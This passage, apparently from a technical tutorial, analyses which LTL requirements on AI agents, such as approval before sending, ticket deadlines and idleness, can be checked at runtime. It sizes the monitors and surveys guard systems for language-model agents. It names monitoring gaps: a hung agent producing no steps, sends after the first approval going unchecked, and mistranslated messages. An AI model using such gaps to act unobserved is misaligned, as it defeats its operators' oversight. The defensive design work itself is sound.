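The approval requirement has almost the same form as ¬spawn U init and is monitorable for the same reason. The monitor needs three states: undecided, satisfied and violated.

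Writing U instead of W would also require that an approval eventually comes. The monitor would be the same, because the two formulas differ only on runs where neither event ever happens, and the monitor stays undecided on those runs. An operator who wants to know whether approvals arrive therefore gains nothing by switching to the stronger formula.

The monitor also shows that the formula may be too weak. Its verdict is final after the first approval, so the agent can then send anything it likes. If every message needs its own approval, the operator can add

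G(send → X(¬send W approve)).

Now {send}{send} violates the requirement after any prefix, because no approval comes between the two messages. The new requirement is still monitorable, but it has no good prefixes, so the monitor has to keep running.

The ticket requirement is the request property with different names, so it is not monitorable. The formula also wrongly allows a single close to answer all earlier opens, whichever tickets they belong to. Using separate propositions for each ticket fixes this, but each resulting formula is still non-monitorable.

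The idleness requirement isn't monitorable either, because after any prefix the agent may stay idle forever or never be idle again. Bollig also lists FG p as non-monitorable.

The last two requirements are more practical to monitor if the agent works in sessions that end. A monitor for finite traces can then report at the end of each session whether a ticket is still open, but it cannot give a final verdict before then.

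### Adding a deadline

A deadline turns the ticket requirement into one that a monitor can check. If the agent has to close a ticket at most k steps after opening it, the formula becomes

G(open → (close ∨ X close ∨ … ∨ Xᵏ close)).

Closing a ticket in the step that opens it also counts. Appending the word {open}∅ᵏ to any prefix now violates the formula, so the requirement is monitorable.

The monitor has to know how many letters are left before the earliest deadline passes. Opening another ticket does not change this number, because the new deadline is later and one close answers both. For k = 3, the monitor has five states:

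| State | Next letter has close | Next letter has open, but not close | Next letter has neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| nothing open | nothing open | 3 letters left | nothing open |
| 3 letters left | nothing open | 2 letters left | 2 letters left |
| 2 letters left | nothing open | 1 letter left | 1 letter left |
| 1 letter left | nothing open | violated | violated |
| violated | violated | violated | violated |

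In general, the monitor has k waiting states plus "nothing open" and "violated", for a total of k + 2. No smaller monitor reports every violation as early as possible. If two waiting states have i and j letters left, with i < j, reading ∅ i times leads from the first to "violated" but not from the second. From "nothing open", reading ∅ never leads to a violation. All k + 2 states therefore behave differently, and each is reachable, so no two can be merged.

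The monitor stays fairly small even when the deadline is long. With one step per second and a deadline of one hour, k is 3,600 and the monitor has 3,602 states, so a program can store the current state as a 12-bit number. The formula, written out as above, contains almost 6.5 million copies of X, but nesting it as close ∨ X(close ∨ X(…)) reduces this to 3,600.

Combining many tickets in one monitor takes far more states. If each of n tickets has its own propositions, the monitor for the whole conjunction has to track every countdown, which takes (k + 1)ⁿ + 1 states. For ten tickets and k = 3, that is 1,048,577 states, whereas ten separate monitors have 50 states in total. Long conjunctions of simple constraints can thus produce huge automata even though the monitor for each constraint is small.

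Separate monitors report violations just as early here, because the tickets are independent. They can report a violation late if two requirements conflict. For example, G(open → X close) and G(open → X ¬close) cannot both hold once a ticket is open. A monitor for the conjunction reports the violation immediately, while the separate monitors must read one more letter.

Adding a deadline also changes the requirement, since an agent that closes a ticket one step late satisfies the original version but violates the new one. A large k avoids alarms about slightly late tickets, but the monitor then takes k steps to report a forgotten one.

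The definition of a step also matters. If the monitor receives a letter only when the agent acts, an agent that hangs produces no more letters and never misses a deadline. The operator can prevent this by sending the monitor a letter at regular intervals.

Another option is to state deadlines in clock time, which requires a timed logic. Bauer and colleagues construct monitors for one such logic, TLTL. For more expressive timed logics, a complete test for monitorability may be impossible. *On the monitorability of linear-time timed logics* (2026) studies a logic for which no algorithm can decide whether a formula is satisfiable, so it builds each monitor from the formula's syntax alone. The monitor's verdicts are always correct, but it may miss some violations or successes even when the formula is monitorable.

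The simplest way to repair the idleness requirement is to tie it to an event. The formula G(done → X G idle) requires the agent to stay idle from the step after it announces that it has finished. Appending {done}∅ to any prefix violates the formula, and the monitor needs three states. The monitor cannot detect an agent that never announces that it has finished, so that case needs a separate deadline.

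### Monitors for language-model agents

Several recent systems apply such checks to agents built on language models. They differ in the requirements they allow, which affects whether a monitorability test would be useful.

*SoK* (2026) surveys formal methods and describes TemporalGuard, which treats a conversation as a run. TemporalGuard translates the messages into propositions and checks safety policies written with operators that refer only to the past. The approval requirement fits this format because it requires every send to have an approval at the same step or earlier. The ticket requirement with a deadline also fits, because it forbids any step where a ticket opened k steps ago and no close has occurred since. The original ticket and idleness requirements don't fit because they are not safety properties. A system that accepts only safety policies needs no separate monitorability test,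 because all safety properties are monitorable.

Agent-C, the system in *Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents* (2025), also concentrates on safety constraints, but it intervenes instead of reporting. It translates the constraints into first-order logic and restricts what the model can generate. In the paper's own evaluation, the agents complied with the constraints in every case. Blocking actions is a good way to stop an email from being sent without approval, but it does not by itself ensure that a ticket gets closed.

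*ProbGuard* (2025) instead estimates how likely an agent is to meet a requirement from its current state. It uses CTL, a logic that describes branching futures, and a model of the agent's behaviour learned from data. The estimate can be informative even when no finite run could settle whether the requirement holds, but it is only as accurate as the learned model.

*Formal Methods Meet LLMs* (2026) monitors language models by progressing LTL formulas, partly because this lets an operator add or remove requirements without building a new automaton. Another reason is that the remaining formula is readable, so it can go into a new prompt that steers the model away from a violation.

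Monitorability matters less for this second use. After the letter {open}, progression turns the ticket requirement into F close ∧ G(open → F close). No verdict will ever follow, but the system can pass F close on to the agent as a reminder that a ticket is still open. An operator who only waits for alarms would wait forever. If a system accepts arbitrary LTL formulas, a monitorability test before deployment could at least warn the operator of this. It is unclear whether any of these systems runs such a test.

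A positive result would not show that messages are translated into propositions correctly. If the translation omits an approval, the next email produces a bad prefix, and the monitor reports a violation that no later event can correct.
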